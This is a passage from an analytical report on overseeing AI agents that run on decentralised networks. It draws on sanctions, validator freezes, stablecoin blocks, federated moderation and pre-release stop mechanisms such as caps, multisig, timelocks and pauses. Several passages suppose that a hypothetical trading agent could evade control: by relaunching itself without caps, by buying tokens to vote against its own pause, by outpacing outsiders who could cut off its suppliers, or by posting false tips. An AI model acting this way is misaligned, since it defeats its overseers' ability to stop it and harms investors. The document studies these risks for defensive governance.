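Anyone who gives money to the trading agent risks its user stealing the money. That risk largely disappears if the user cannot access the private key. Hu and colleagues found that this was part of the appeal of decentralised agents when they interviewed developers, founders and experts involved with them. They asked why people build such agents, what roles the agents come to play, and how their builders handle oversight when something goes wrong.

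The motives were partly political. The study names decentralisation, privacy, resistance to censorship and community ownership as the main ones. Supporters also hope that agents will avoid the mistakes and corruption of human managers. Hu and colleagues write that followers of Truth Terminal trusted it because, without a human operator, nobody could manipulate it for gain.

That trust is not entirely well founded. Hu and colleagues note that systems said to need no trust often just move that trust to code, hardware or the process for changing the rules. A person wrote Truth Terminal's software, and outsiders can try to influence an agent by planting false information where it will read and store it. Claims that no humans are involved also need checking. The study describes ai16z as an investment fund "fully managed" by an agent, but says in the same sentence that its members supply recommendations.

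The interviewees included cautious adopters and critics as well as enthusiasts, and their main worries were unpredictable behaviour and having no one to hold responsible. Both problems get worse when the agent runs in a TEE. Suppose a fault makes the trading agent buy the same token every minute. The TEE that stops the user from stealing the investors' money also stops the user from fixing the fault, while the investors watch their losses grow on the public ledger.

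Hu and colleagues call this a paradox because people are putting unreliable models inside systems designed to carry out instructions reliably. They recommend flexible fail-safes, which would remove some of the independence that builders wanted. The interviews explain why people already interested in these agents value that independence, but they cannot show how many investors would accept the risk of a fault to avoid the risk of theft.

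### Whether "categorically inapplicable" goes too far

Most known agents, however, still have an operator, or at least a supplier who can stop them. Nearly all of the 30 products surveyed by Staufer and colleagues depend on one of three families of closed models, and Hu and colleagues accept that the company behind such a model has a "kill-switch". Truth Terminal depended on the platform X. Agents funded by their own tokens need buyers and somewhere to trade them. Qu and colleagues, who expect fully self-sovereign agents soon, acknowledge that none exists yet.

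However, the survey covers 30 prominent products, so it would probably miss an obscure agent on a rented machine. Studies of tokens can also miss agents. Shen and colleagues found 441 projects that had public code but no token, and they note that their methods would not detect a project with neither. Counting known agents therefore cannot establish how many agents have no operator.

Hu and Rong qualify the phrase "categorically inapplicable" elsewhere in the paper. They describe sovereignty as a matter of degree, say that an agent can have it over its money but not its social media account, and call it premature to conclude that governance is impossible. On this reading, the phrase fits human approval of an agent whose maker included no approval step. It does not fit moderation of an agent that needs an audience, or approval of one whose money sits in a contract that requires a second signature.

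Qu and colleagues give the best reply to the objection. They argue that companies and governments with central control can make sovereign agents rarer but cannot prevent them from existing, and that a few could matter a great deal, as early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) did. This is a reasonable argument about what could happen, but it does not show that approval and moderation have already stopped working for agents in general.

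How soon the balance could change depends partly on whether agents can pay their own way. Qu and colleagues express the requirement as an inequality:

expected revenue ≥ cost of the model + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

The maker of the model MiniMax M2.5 reports that it costs about one dollar an hour to run. At that price, an agent that ran around the clock would spend 8,760 dollars a year. If it had 10,000 dollars to invest, it would need an annual return of almost 88% to cover its operating cost. If it ran for only an hour a day, it would spend 365 dollars a year and need a return of less than 4%, before fees and losses.

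A modest trading agent might therefore cover its costs in a good year, but one that works constantly would need far more capital or a better source of income. Paid work is the obvious alternative, and Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which a leading agent completed only 2.5% of freelance projects. Models have improved a good deal since then, so the figure is a poor guide to what an agent could earn now. Qu and colleagues also note that researchers lack good tests that measure an agent's income and costs together.

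## What sanctions, freezes and federated moderation show about stopping decentralised systems

AI agents without an operator are so new that there is little record of anyone trying to stop one. Other systems have run on decentralised networks for years, and governments, companies and volunteers have tried to restrain several of them. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on smart contracts that nobody controls, the validators of one blockchain took money back from a thief, and the issuers of some digital currencies freeze accounts.

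These cases involve the same kinds of validators, nodes and contracts that the hardest form of the trading agent relies on, so they are good evidence of how the people behind that infrastructure behave under pressure. They are weaker evidence of how an agent would fare. If a website stops offering access to a smart contract, the contract cannot look for another website, whereas an agent might. But a contract stays on the ledger even if nobody uses it, while the trading agent has to keep earning its rent, so pressure that only makes a contract less popular could bankrupt an agent.

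### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that makes it harder to see who is paying whom on a public ledger. People deposit a fixed amount, such as 1 ether, into a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a different account. If 1,000 people have deposited, an observer has a one in a thousand chance of guessing who made a given withdrawal. Its users include people who want privacy and criminals such as North Korea's Lazarus Group, which stole more than 600 million dollars from the blockchain project Ronin in 2022 and sent some of the money through Tornado Cash.

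In 2020, the developers of Tornado Cash gave up their power to change its contracts (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, 2024). After that, nobody could alter them without changing Ethereum itself. On 8 August 2022, the US Treasury added Tornado Cash to its sanctions list, alleging that people had laundered more than 7 billion dollars through it since 2019. Americans could no longer legally use it, but most foreigners still could, so some use would have continued even if everyone had obeyed the sanctions.

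Three months earlier, the Treasury had sanctioned Blender.io, which provided a similar service for Bitcoin but had an operator who held users' money. *Blockchain Censorship* (Wahrstätter, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2023) reports that the sanctions ended Blender.io's service. Tornado Cash's contracts kept working after it was sanctioned.

#### Most users left

Although the contracts remained open to anyone, far fewer people used them. Brownworth and colleagues found that average weekly deposits on Ethereum fell from about 1,184 before the sanctions to 307 between then and December 2023, while withdrawals fell from 1,093 to 341. Wahrstätter and colleagues measured a drop of 84% within two months. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) found that use fell by more than 90% within a month on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon. The percentages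 differ partly because the studies cover different periods.

People had several reasons to leave Tornado Cash. Its main websites went offline, some exchanges blocked payments connected with it, and major wallet programs removed it or displayed warnings. Some companies that pass transactions on to the blockchain refused to handle its transactions. Cristodaro and colleagues think the damage to its reputation put off newcomers more than any technical obstacle did. They also suggest that use fell almost as steeply on the two blockchains with weaker American ties because the same wallets serve all three. They did not measure these causes separately, so it is unclear how much each mattered.

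The studies disagree about how much money stayed in the pools, which matters because a bigger pool offers better privacy. Cristodaro and colleagues write that the Ethereum pools lost over two-thirds of their value within 18 months and kept shrinking. Brownworth and colleagues found that every pool except the largest held more on average after the sanctions than before.

The deposit and withdrawal counts that Cristodaro and colleagues publish fit the second account better. By June 2025 users had made 40,088 deposits of 100 ether and 38,794 withdrawals, which leaves about 129,000 ether in that pool. The three smaller pools bring the total to about 148,000, roughly a quarter less than the little over 200,000 held before the sanctions. Tornado Cash therefore kept a much larger share of its money than of its traffic, but the number of new depositors also fell, which weakens the privacy it can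 offer.

None of this shows that criminals laundered less money, because Cristodaro and colleagues had no similar unsanctioned service for comparison and could not see users who moved to other services.

#### Who left its transactions out

The sanctions also put pressure on the people who add transactions to Ethereum's ledger. Until September 2022, these were miners, who secured the network with computing power. Ethermine, a group of miners with 22% of that power, refused Tornado Cash transactions, and the daily number of blocks containing them fell by about 200, or a third.

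Validators then replaced miners, and most of them stopped putting together their own blocks. A block now usually reaches the ledger in three steps:

1. A specialised company, called a builder, chooses the transactions and puts them in order.
2. A relay, which is an intermediary, checks the block and offers it to the validator whose turn it is.
3. The validator sees who built each block on offer and how much it pays, but not what it contains, and picks one.

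Some of the largest relays began to screen out transactions involving addresses on the sanctions list. By October 2022, more than half of new blocks appeared to exclude these transactions, according to Haig's *More Than Half of Ethereum Network is Excluding U.S.-Sanctioned Wallets*. The share reached about 80% in November but fell to 27% by May 2023 because many validators had switched to relays that did not screen, according to The Block's *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%* (2023).

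These figures are counts of blocks that came through screening relays, not counts of refusals. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that every relay that promised to comply with the sanctions still let some forbidden transactions through. Wahrstätter and colleagues looked at who made the blocks and concluded that, over two months, at least 46% came from parties that censored transactions.

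Even a high share has a surprisingly small effect, because a transaction needs only one willing builder or validator. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so the average wait is roughly:

average wait = 12 seconds ÷ share of blocks that would accept the transaction

| Share of blocks that exclude it | Average wait |
|---|---|
| None | 12 seconds |
| 46% | 22 seconds |
| 80% | 1 minute |
| 89% | 1 minute 49 seconds |
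| 99% | 20 minutes |
| 100% | It never gets in |

The formula assumes that the transaction pays a high enough fee and that builders willing to include it come up at random. Wahrstätter and colleagues measured shorter delays than the table suggests. Tornado Cash transactions took 15.8 seconds on average in August 2022 and 29.3 seconds in November, when screening was near its peak. Some of that increase came from the new way of making blocks, which slowed other transactions too.

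The 89% in the table comes from a later episode. On 17 August 2023, a US court ruled that the Treasury could apply sanctions to smart contracts. By the end of the month, builders responsible for 89% of blocks had stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. Several large builders had regularly included them until then. Brownworth and colleagues take this as evidence that builders had been waiting for the law to become clear. From then until the data end in December, one company, Titan Builder, included nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions handled by the 12 largest builders. It had made 10.6% of Ethereum's blocks since February.

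#### Whether Ethereum resisted or was lucky

Brownworth and colleagues call Ethereum's resistance to censorship fragile because it depended so heavily on Titan. Two of them give a more favourable account in *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog. They stress that the two largest validators, with about 40% of blocks between them, never stopped accepting blocks with Tornado Cash transactions. They conclude that the validators were acting on principle and not for money, because these blocks paid 15% to 23% less in priority fees than others.

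Validators may have kept accepting Titan's blocks on principle, or they may have been indifferent, since a validator that never checks who built a block would do the same. Depending on Titan may also be less dangerous than it sounds, because anyone can become a builder and validators can still make their own blocks. If Titan had stopped including Tornado Cash transactions, and willing builders and validators had produced only 1% of blocks, a Tornado Cash user would have waited about 20 minutes.

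To shut the transactions out completely, validators would also have had to reject others' blocks for containing them. Martin Koppelmann, co-founder of the blockchain project Gnosis, warned in October 2022 that the screening majority could eventually do this, as Haig reported. Wahrstätter and colleagues prove that no blockchain of this kind can withstand censorship once more than half its validators take part. But refusing to build on somebody else's block is much more drastic than leaving a transaction out of one's own, and Brownworth and colleagues saw no effort to do so.

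Ethereum's developers also want to make it harder for builders to delay transactions. Under a planned change called FOCIL, a committee of validators would list pending transactions that the next block must include. DL News reports criticism that this would expose validators to new risks by making them include transactions from sanctioned addresses. In *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists*, Spiesberger (2026) argues that the plan is too weak, because bribing the whole committee to leave out a transaction would cost less than 2 euros a block. He proposes that a builder who ignores the list should lose the entire block reward. Spiesberger expected FOCIL in late 2026, but the developers have not set a date. If either version works as intended, builders will lose most of their power to delay payments by an agent like the trading agent, even when they have good reason to.

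#### The courts and Roman Storm

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the August 2023 ruling and sided with the users who had challenged the sanctions. Its decision concerned smart contracts that nobody can change. In March 2025 the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list. Cristodaro and colleagues found no recovery in use afterwards, but their data end in June 2025, and three months may be too short for users and wallet companies to return.

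The government could also prosecute people. It charged Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's developers, with conspiring to launder money, run an unlicensed money transmitting business and violate sanctions. In August 2025 a jury in Manhattan convicted him on the licensing charge but could not agree on the other two, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*. In March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry him on those two charges in October. Storm had by then asked the judge to throw out the conviction for lack of evidence.

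Convicting Storm would not switch off the contracts, because he has no more control over them than anyone else. It could still discourage other developers from releasing software they cannot withdraw, possibly including AI agents.

### Sui's validators take money back from a thief

Validators on Sui, a younger blockchain than Ethereum, have gone much further. On 22 May 2025 a thief took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs on smart contracts on Sui. The thief moved roughly $61 million to Ethereum before Sui's validators intervened, according to CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack*. *Sui validators freeze majority of stolen funds in $220M Cetus hack* quotes the Sui Foundation, which supports the network, as saying that many validators were "ignoring transactions on those addresses until further notice". This froze the remaining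 $162 million, about 73% of the total.

Only the thief had the private keys needed to return the frozen money, so Cetus asked for a change to Sui's software that would make the keys unnecessary. According to the Sui Foundation, the new version would let a chosen address act in the thief's place for exactly two transactions, one for each account that held stolen money. The money would go to a wallet that required four of six signatures, with Cetus, the foundation and the security auditor OtterSec holding two keys each.

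Voting opened on 27 May. Each validator's vote counted in proportion to the money it had deposited or that others had entrusted to it, and the foundation excluded its own share to stay neutral. Two days later, validators with 90.9% of the total had voted in favour, and the vote closed early. The decision came a week after the theft. Cetus planned to use its own reserves and a loan from the foundation to cover the money that had already left Sui.

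The result was clear, but validators with just over a quarter of the voting power could have approved the change, because the rules required only that more than half of the voting power take part and that more votes be cast for than against.

In *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*, Jakobson compares the Sui vote with Ethereum's 2016 vote to restore stolen funds, which split the community. The objection in both cases is that a network that can take money from a thief can take it from anybody. Defenders can point out that the Sui change worked for only two transactions, but the people who wrote it chose that limit, and a later proposal could set a different one.

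The Cetus case shows that the trading agent could lose control of its money even if it alone held the key. If the agent kept its savings on Sui and used them to commit a large theft, the validators could freeze the account and transfer the money without finding the machine the agent runs on or breaking into its TEE. They probably wouldn't do this over a false tip that cost the agent's followers a few thousand dollars. The Cetus theft was enormous, the victims noticed it almost at once, and hardly anyone disputed who owned the money. A case with small or scattered losses might never reach a vote.

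### Freezes by stablecoin issuers

A stablecoin is a digital token designed to keep the value of an ordinary currency, usually the US dollar. The two largest are USDT, from the company Tether, and USDC, from Circle. Both run on permissionless blockchains, but each token's smart contract lets the company block any address from sending it. The company can do this without a vote or the cooperation of validators, because they enforce the block automatically when they run the contract.

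*Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (2026) identified 2,418 blocked addresses for USDT and 341 for USDC. When the issuers blocked them, these addresses held about $1.41 billion and $108 million respectively, together more than nine times what Sui's validators froze after the Cetus theft. These sums exclude money moved out before the freeze took effect. Many of the addresses were empty or nearly so, which suggests that the issuers often acted too late, although they may also have other reasons to block an empty address.

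The totals can't show how much crime the freezes prevented, because nobody knows how much stolen money went through addresses the companies never blocked. They also don't show how many blocked people had done nothing wrong. A wrongly blocked owner has to persuade the company that made the decision to reverse it, as a suspended social media user does, but with savings at stake.

People who object to this power can hold a currency without an issuer, such as ether. The trading agent could too, but it would lose money if the price of ether fell, and some suppliers might accept only stablecoins. If it kept its savings in USDC, Circle could stop it from spending them even though only the agent had the private key. But Circle would first need a reason to look at the account, and it would see only the payments.

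### Social networks without a central owner

The trading agent's false tip is a different kind of problem, because it does harm when people read it. A company can moderate posts on its own social network, but some networks have no company in control. Mastodon is free software that anyone can use to run a small social network on a server. The servers exchange posts through a shared protocol, so users of one can follow and reply to users of another. This is called federation.

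Each server's administrator decides what users of that server may post and can delete their accounts. Administrators have less power over users of other servers. Mastodon lets them hide a single outside account, keep a whole server's posts out of public view, or cut off all exchange with that server, which users call defederation. A blocked server keeps running, and its posts still reach every server that has not blocked it.

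If the agent posts the false tip from an account on somebody else's Mastodon server, the administrator can delete the account, as a company could. But if the agent's user runs the server, only that user can delete the account, and other administrators must each decide whether to block it.

How much a block achieves depends on how the agent's followers are spread across servers. Suppose 6,000 of its 10,000 followers use one large server and the other 4,000 are spread evenly over 80 small ones. The large server's administrator could cut off 60% of the followers with one decision. The administrators of 60 small servers would each have to block the agent to cut off another 30% of the followers. If each administrator took 10 minutes to read a complaint and look at the account, those 60 blocks would take 10 hours of work, much of it probably by volunteers, and affect half as many people as the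 first block.

Administrators can save time by sharing lists of servers to block. A widely used list can help them isolate a harmful server quickly, but it also gives its maintainers much of the power that federation was supposed to spread out. A mistake on the list could cut off a harmless server from users whose administrators never checked that server.

An agent's user may also respond to a block by setting up another server. The agent would then have to start again without its followers, as it would after a suspension on an ordinary platform.

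Bluesky's design separates the servers that store people's posts from the apps that display them, and both from the services that moderate them. A moderation service, called a labeller, attaches labels such as "spam" to posts or accounts. Users subscribe to the labellers they trust and choose whether the app hides a labelled post, shows it behind a warning or ignores the label. Anyone can run a labeller, so a group of investors could start one to label accounts that post false tips about tokens.

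Such a label would protect the people who subscribe to it, but the followers most likely to fall for a false tip are probably not among them. The company behind Bluesky can do more, because it runs the main app and a labeller that applies to everyone who uses that app. It can also remove an account from the app altogether. The account may survive on an independent storage server and appear in other apps, but as long as most people use the company's app, removal has nearly the same effect as suspension on an ordinary platform.

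### Why the number of operators is a poor guide

In each of these cases, the outcome depended on how few parties had to refuse before somebody lost something they could not easily replace. Sui's many validators did not protect the thief's money, because most of them quickly agreed that it was stolen. Having many validators does not protect a USDC balance either, because one company can freeze it. The builders of nearly nine-tenths of Ethereum's blocks refused Tornado Cash transactions, but this only slowed them down. Much more of the damage to Tornado Cash came from refusals by websites, wallets and exchanges, which ordinary users found hard to do without.

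That is also the best reason to expect outsiders to have some control over an agent on a decentralised network. The trading agent would be vulnerable to them if it kept its savings in a stablecoin, sent its payments through one company's node, or had most of its followers on one large server. But Tornado Cash did not change in response to the sanctions, and the thief on Sui moved too slowly to keep most of the stolen money. A capable agent could notice sooner which suppliers it depended on, and outsiders would then have less time to stop it.

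## Approval, limits and stop mechanisms written in before release

If the trading agent's user had kept a way to stop it, outsiders would not have to work out which suppliers it depends on. The user can keep this control by putting the agent's money in a smart contract before launch, instead of in an account that only the agent's private key controls. The agent can still order payments, but the money moves only if the order meets the conditions in the contract's code.

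*The Feasibility of a Smart Contract "Kill Switch"* (2024) notes that Ethereum offers no way to interrupt a contract from outside, so the conditions have to be in the code from the start. Hu and Rong argue that choices made before release matter more when later intervention is difficult, and ask how builders could prove they have kept to such commitments. Remote attestation of the agent's code is a partial answer.

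The user could choose among five mechanisms, or combine them.

| Mechanism | Example for the trading agent | Condition of human approval it restores | What people must do later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps and lists | At most 1,000 dollars in any 24 hours, and only to named recipients | A binding refusal, which the user decides in advance | Nothing |
| Several key holders | Three of five people must sign any payment above 500 dollars | A gate and a binding refusal | Answer each request |
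| Delay | Any payment above 500 dollars waits 24 hours in a public queue | Time, and some visibility | Check the queue |
| Pause | One order blocks all payments | A binding refusal at any moment | Notice that something is wrong |
| Expiring permission | The agent may spend for 30 days, then needs a renewal | A gate at which silence counts as a refusal | Review the agent regularly |

None of these makes anyone a better judge of trades, although a group of key holders could include an expert.

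### Caps and lists of permitted actions

Suppose a fault makes the trading agent spend 200 dollars on the same token every minute. Without a cap, it would use up its 10,000 dollars in 50 minutes. With the cap in the table, the contract would reject the sixth purchase, even if the user was asleep.

*AESP* (2026), a proposed set of rules for agents' payments, runs eight checks in a fixed order. They cover the payment's size, time of day, recipient and blockchain, as well as running totals for the day, week and month, which catch an agent that splits a large purchase into small ones. A person must authorise any change that gives the agent more freedom. But if several policies cover the same payment, the most permissive one applies, so one careless policy can override a strict one.

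A limit works best where the agent cannot ignore it. According to *Agent Contracts* (2026), an agent may exceed a budget that appears only in its prompt, whereas separate software can count the agent's actions and halt it. Such software can measure the cost of a language model call only after the call ends, so the agent can still exceed its budget by one call. A smart contract, however, has the exact amount of a payment before releasing it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) therefore recommends putting firm limits as close to the agent's wallet as possible.

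The code that enforces a spending limit can be faulty. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of smart-contract accounts that issue temporary keys with spending limits. The auditors found that one sequence of calls could bypass the limit and drain the account. A separate error gave every temporary key the same permissions. Xia and colleagues also assessed six technical standards for delegating permissions. Five were still drafts and none was final, though developers often use draft standards.

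Caps also restrict only what code can measure. If the trading agent buys $200 worth of a token and then posts a false tip about it, the purchase is within every limit, and the post never passes through the contract.

Some networks can check a broader kind of rule. With the Phylax Credible Layer, which the blockchain network Linea adopted in January 2026, a project lists outcomes that should never occur. The operator who decides the order of transactions simulates each transaction and drops any that would cause one of those outcomes. The trading agent's user could forbid any transaction that cuts the value of the agent's savings by more than a fifth, but would have to trust the operator to apply the rule.

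### Approval by several key holders

Suppose five people each hold a key, and a payment above 500 dollars needs three signatures. If each person is available 80% of the time, the chance that exactly three are available is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2², because there are 10 ways to choose three people from five. Adding the chances for four and five gives the chance that the group can approve a payment:

0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 0.9421, or about 94%

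The same method gives the chance that a thief could approve one. If each key has a 5% chance of being in a thief's hands, the thief has three or more about 0.12% of the time. Other thresholds give these results:

| Signatures needed | Enough holders are available | A thief has enough keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 22.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 73.7% | 0.003% |
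| 5 of 5 | 32.8% | 0.00003% |

These figures assume that the five keys are independent, so that losing one key or failing to reach one holder doesn't change the odds for the others. Shared custody breaks this assumption. If three of the holders store their keys with the same company, and it is available 80% of the time, approval is possible only 80% of the time, because the other two holders cannot approve anything alone. If thieves have a 5% chance of breaking into the company, they have a 5% chance of controlling the money, about 43 times the earlier figure.

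Holders can also share a weakness if they use the same type of device or work in the same office. In October 2024, attackers took about 50 million dollars from Radiant Capital, a lending service that required several signatures, after compromising the hardware wallets that stored signers' keys. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) reports that it took almost two hours to halt the theft on all the affected blockchains.

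The 94% is the chance that three people can answer, whether or not they answer correctly. If all five see the same misleading description of a payment, they may all make the same mistake. Collecting signatures also takes time. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) warns that the delay may be too long for high-frequency trading, though it would probably be acceptable for an agent that trades once a day.

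### Delays before large transactions

A timelock delays large payments, so the agent can order one without prior approval and people still have time to cancel it. Without the delay, the blockchain would record the payment within seconds. The queue of delayed payments is public, so followers can watch it too, though like the ledger it doesn't show the agent's reasons.

The delay has to be at least as long as the time between the user's checks of the queue. If the user checks every 24 hours, a 24-hour delay ensures that they see every large payment before it goes out. With a six-hour delay, they would see only about a quarter of these payments in time, assuming the agent orders them at random times. A longer delay costs more when prices move, because a trade may no longer make sense by the time it goes through.

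Blockchain projects commonly delay changes to their own rules by holding them in a queue. Five large projects had queued 1,548 proposals by June 2025, of which 1,521 went ahead (Messias and Ide, 2025, *Fairness in Token Delegation*). People stopped at most 27, or fewer than 2%, since some of those may still have been waiting. Earlier votes may have already removed bad proposals, or few people may have looked at the queue. These were also changes that people had debated and approved, unlike a payment that an agent orders by itself.

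### Pauses and expiring permissions

A pause lets someone block an agent's future payments. *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022) describes an emergency stop that the developer, the project team or a regulator could trigger, depending on whom the code names. The trading agent's contract would then reject every payment until someone lifted the pause, but the agent could keep posting until its prepaid computing time ran out. It could be stopped sooner if its program checked the contract for a stop signal before each action.

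Anyone who can pause the agent, including a thief with a stolen key, could also keep its money frozen forever. *Rectifying Administrated ERC20 Tokens* (2021) proposes a pause that ends automatically after a deadline and that nobody can repeat for some time afterwards. With these limits, the user could let any one of several trustees trigger the pause. In the example with five key holders, the user could require three signatures to release money but only one to pause. Someone would be available to pause the agent 99.97% of the time. A thief would have a 22.6% chance of holding a key that could pause it, but could only interrupt it temporarily.

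A pause must block every way of moving funds. During an attack in November 2025, the blockchain company Sonic Labs froze accounts that it suspected belonged to the attacker. According to Elem and Talmon, the attacker still got away with 78.5% of the funds, because the freeze blocked direct transfers but not transfers that the frozen accounts had authorised another account to make.

An expiring permission ends even if nobody notices a problem. If the user loses interest in the trading agent or dies, its right to spend ends within 30 days. But a useful agent may also stop by accident. Suppose renewal requires three of the five key holders, who get one chance a month to sign, and each renewal has a 94.2% chance of succeeding. The chance of 12 renewals in a row is then 0.942^12, or about 49%. Giving the key holders a week to sign would make accidental lapses much rarer. Regular renewals may also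 become a habit, as approvals did for the code reviewers Yu and colleagues studied.

Letting an agent's permission expire limits the agent, but letting the power to stop it expire can leave nobody able to intervene. Balancer, an exchange that runs on smart contracts, let its developers pause certain pools of money only for a fixed period after launch, so that users could eventually rely on nobody being able to interfere. When an attacker struck in November 2025, the team limited the loss by pausing the newer pools, but its power to pause the older ones had expired. Elem and Talmon recommend ending this kind of power only after the code has passed specific security tests, not on a fixed date.

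### Who holds the power to stop

The user could keep the power to pause the trading agent, give it to a named council, or leave it to a vote by holders of a particular digital token. Elem and Talmon compared similar arrangements in 52 cases where people intervened to protect blockchain projects, mostly from thefts. The last two columns of the table apply Elem and Talmon's times to the faulty trading agent, assuming that the tokens it buys are worthless and that a vote takes three days.

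| Holder of the power | Cases | Typical time to act | Loss without a cap | Loss with a cap of 1,000 dollars in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of key holders, often the developers | 38 | About 30 minutes | 6,000 dollars | 1,000 dollars |
| A council with a limited mandate | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | All 10,000 dollars | 1,000 dollars |
| A vote | 5 | Days to weeks | All 10,000 dollars | 3,000 dollars |

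A cap makes a slow decision much less harmful, and it might let the user give a council the power to stop the agent instead of keeping it.

The times are probably optimistic for an agent that nobody watches closely, because Elem and Talmon measure from the first credible alert and include only cases where somebody intervened. An older study, *SoK: Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Attacks* (2022), gives less favourable results. It found that 87 of 183 financial projects that suffered attacks or similar incidents had a pause function, but only 51 of the 87 used it within 48 hours, and just one within the first hour. Monitoring may have improved since then.

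Votes had the highest average success score, at 87.8%, compared with 54.4% for councils and 38.0% for key holders. The average for votes covers five cases, including the decisions to return stolen money on Sui and Ethereum, so it does not show that votes are the best way to stop harm. Elem and Talmon treat votes as better suited to recovering money than to stopping an attack.

### Votes of token holders

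A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a project whose token holders vote on its rules and spending. Usually one token gives one vote, and holders can delegate their votes. If the trading agent had issued its own token, the holders could vote on whether to pause the agent.

Few of them might take part. Xia and colleagues cite research that found an average participation rate of 6.3% in DAOs, with the top tenth of voters controlling 76.2% of the voting power. If holders of only 6.3% of tokens voted on the trading agent, somebody with 3.2% of all tokens could decide the vote alone. *Democracy for DAOs* (2025) found higher turnout, about 64% of voting power, in a group of DAOs on the Internet Computer blockchain. But participation there was typically lower on critical proposals, which would presumably include a decision to stop an agent.

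Power is often concentrated even when many people vote. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023) found that fewer than 10 participants held a majority of votes in 17 of 21 systems. In four large DAOs that *Blockchain Governance* (2024) examined, the three biggest voters could often decide the result if they agreed. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a review of research on DAOs, cites a study of 872 DAOs. In 7.54% of them, developers, owners and other insiders had enough votes on average to decide alone. A vote may therefore work much like a council, but more slowly and without a clear list of members.

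Anyone with enough money can also buy votes. In 14.8% of the proposals in a study described by *Strategic Vote Timing in Online Elections With Public Tallies* (2024), people had traded more tokens in the previous 100 days than a majority required. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) describes a 2024 case in which attackers instead borrowed tokens, used them to approve a proposal, and sent a project's funds to themselves. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) adds that large-scale bribery is a realistic threat in DAOs, though it is rarely a practical concern in ordinary elections.

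An agent could buy votes as well. Xia and colleagues found no DAO that limits the voting power of AI agents, and such a limit would require a reliable way to tell agents from people. The trading agent could therefore hold its own token and vote against being paused. Human holders have a conflict of interest too, because a false tip that makes money for the agent may raise the token's price.

Some designers would still give such bodies a larger role. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, proposes independent checks before an agent takes any irreversible action, with escalation to a "Judicial DAO". Ruan works for the foundation behind the system, and the unreviewed paper illustrates the system with a hypothetical case rather than testing it. A Judicial DAO that relied on token votes could have the same problems of low turnout and purchased influence.

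### The return of a trusted party

Many builders wanted to remove the need for trust, and Hu and Rong note that a kill switch contradicts this aim. If the trading agent's user can freeze the money that followers invested, the followers must trust the user not to demand a payment to release it. A government or criminal could also force the user to act.

Elem and Talmon treat the resulting distrust as a cost that a project bears even if nobody ever uses the power:

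expected cost = cost of distrust + chance of an incident × (time to stop it × loss per minute + disruption to others)

Suppose the trading agent has a 10% chance each year of developing the buying fault, and pausing it disrupts nobody else. Without a cap, the expected loss is 600 dollars a year if the user can pause the agent and 1,000 dollars if only a vote can. Letting the user pause it is then worthwhile only if doing so adds less than 400 dollars a year in distrust. With the cap, that limit falls to 200 dollars. Elem and Talmon admit that nobody can measure the cost of distrust with much confidence, so the formula is more useful for comparing designs than for precise calculation.

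Some projects have decided that the drawbacks of emergency powers are too great. MakerDAO, which issues a stablecoin and now calls itself Sky, dropped an emergency shutdown system. Elem and Talmon say such systems are hard to maintain because somebody could trigger them maliciously and closing everything down is very difficult. StakeWise, another financial project, used emergency powers to recover $20.7 million in November 2025, and its team then started a vote to give those powers up.

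Defenders reply that the power can be much narrower than full control. The trading agent's contract could let the user block payments but never redirect them, so the user could not steal the savings. The emergency committee of Curve, an exchange, can stop the issue of new tokens, for example, but cannot freeze customers' deposits or withdrawals. In the 52 cases, actions against particular accounts or functions did about as well as broader shutdowns, with average success scores of 43.5% and 40.4%. The small difference could be due to chance, or people may have used narrow measures in easier cases.

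The contract can also publicly record in the ledger who holds the power and every time they use it. Delaying any change that expands the holder's power gives followers time to withdraw their money. A pause has to work immediately, or the agent could spend everything first. These limits reduce what a dishonest holder can do, but followers still have to accept that somebody can interrupt the agent.

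### Agents whose makers leave these controls out

Nothing on a permissionless network forces makers to adopt these mechanisms. Investors could refuse to fund an agent without a cap or a pause, since they can read the contract's code before investing. That pressure would not affect an agent that needs no investors, such as one built to steal from other people's contracts. A law could require makers to include a way to shut an agent down, but somebody would have to enforce it against makers who ignored it.

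Even a careful maker controls only part of what happens after release. A pause stops payments from one contract, but it doesn't delete the model or the program that uses it. Anyone with a copy of both could launch the agent again with a new key and no cap. The pause would protect the 10,000 dollars in the contract, but the original agent could still open another account and spend new income from there unless its program prevented this.

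## Agent identity, reputation and deposits

If an agent's maker left out the pause and the spending cap, people and companies can still refuse to do business with the agent. An ordinary social network can suspend an account for everybody, but on a decentralised network each customer or supplier has to decide separately. To decide well, they need to recognise the agent, find out how it has behaved, and have some assurance that it would lose more than it gained by cheating them.

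Suppose the trading agent starts investing other people's money for a fee, and a customer is considering giving it 10,000 dollars. The agent could steal the money by spending it on a worthless token it had issued itself, then blame the loss on a bad market. The customer has never met the agent's user and may not know whether the agent has one.

### What an identifier points to

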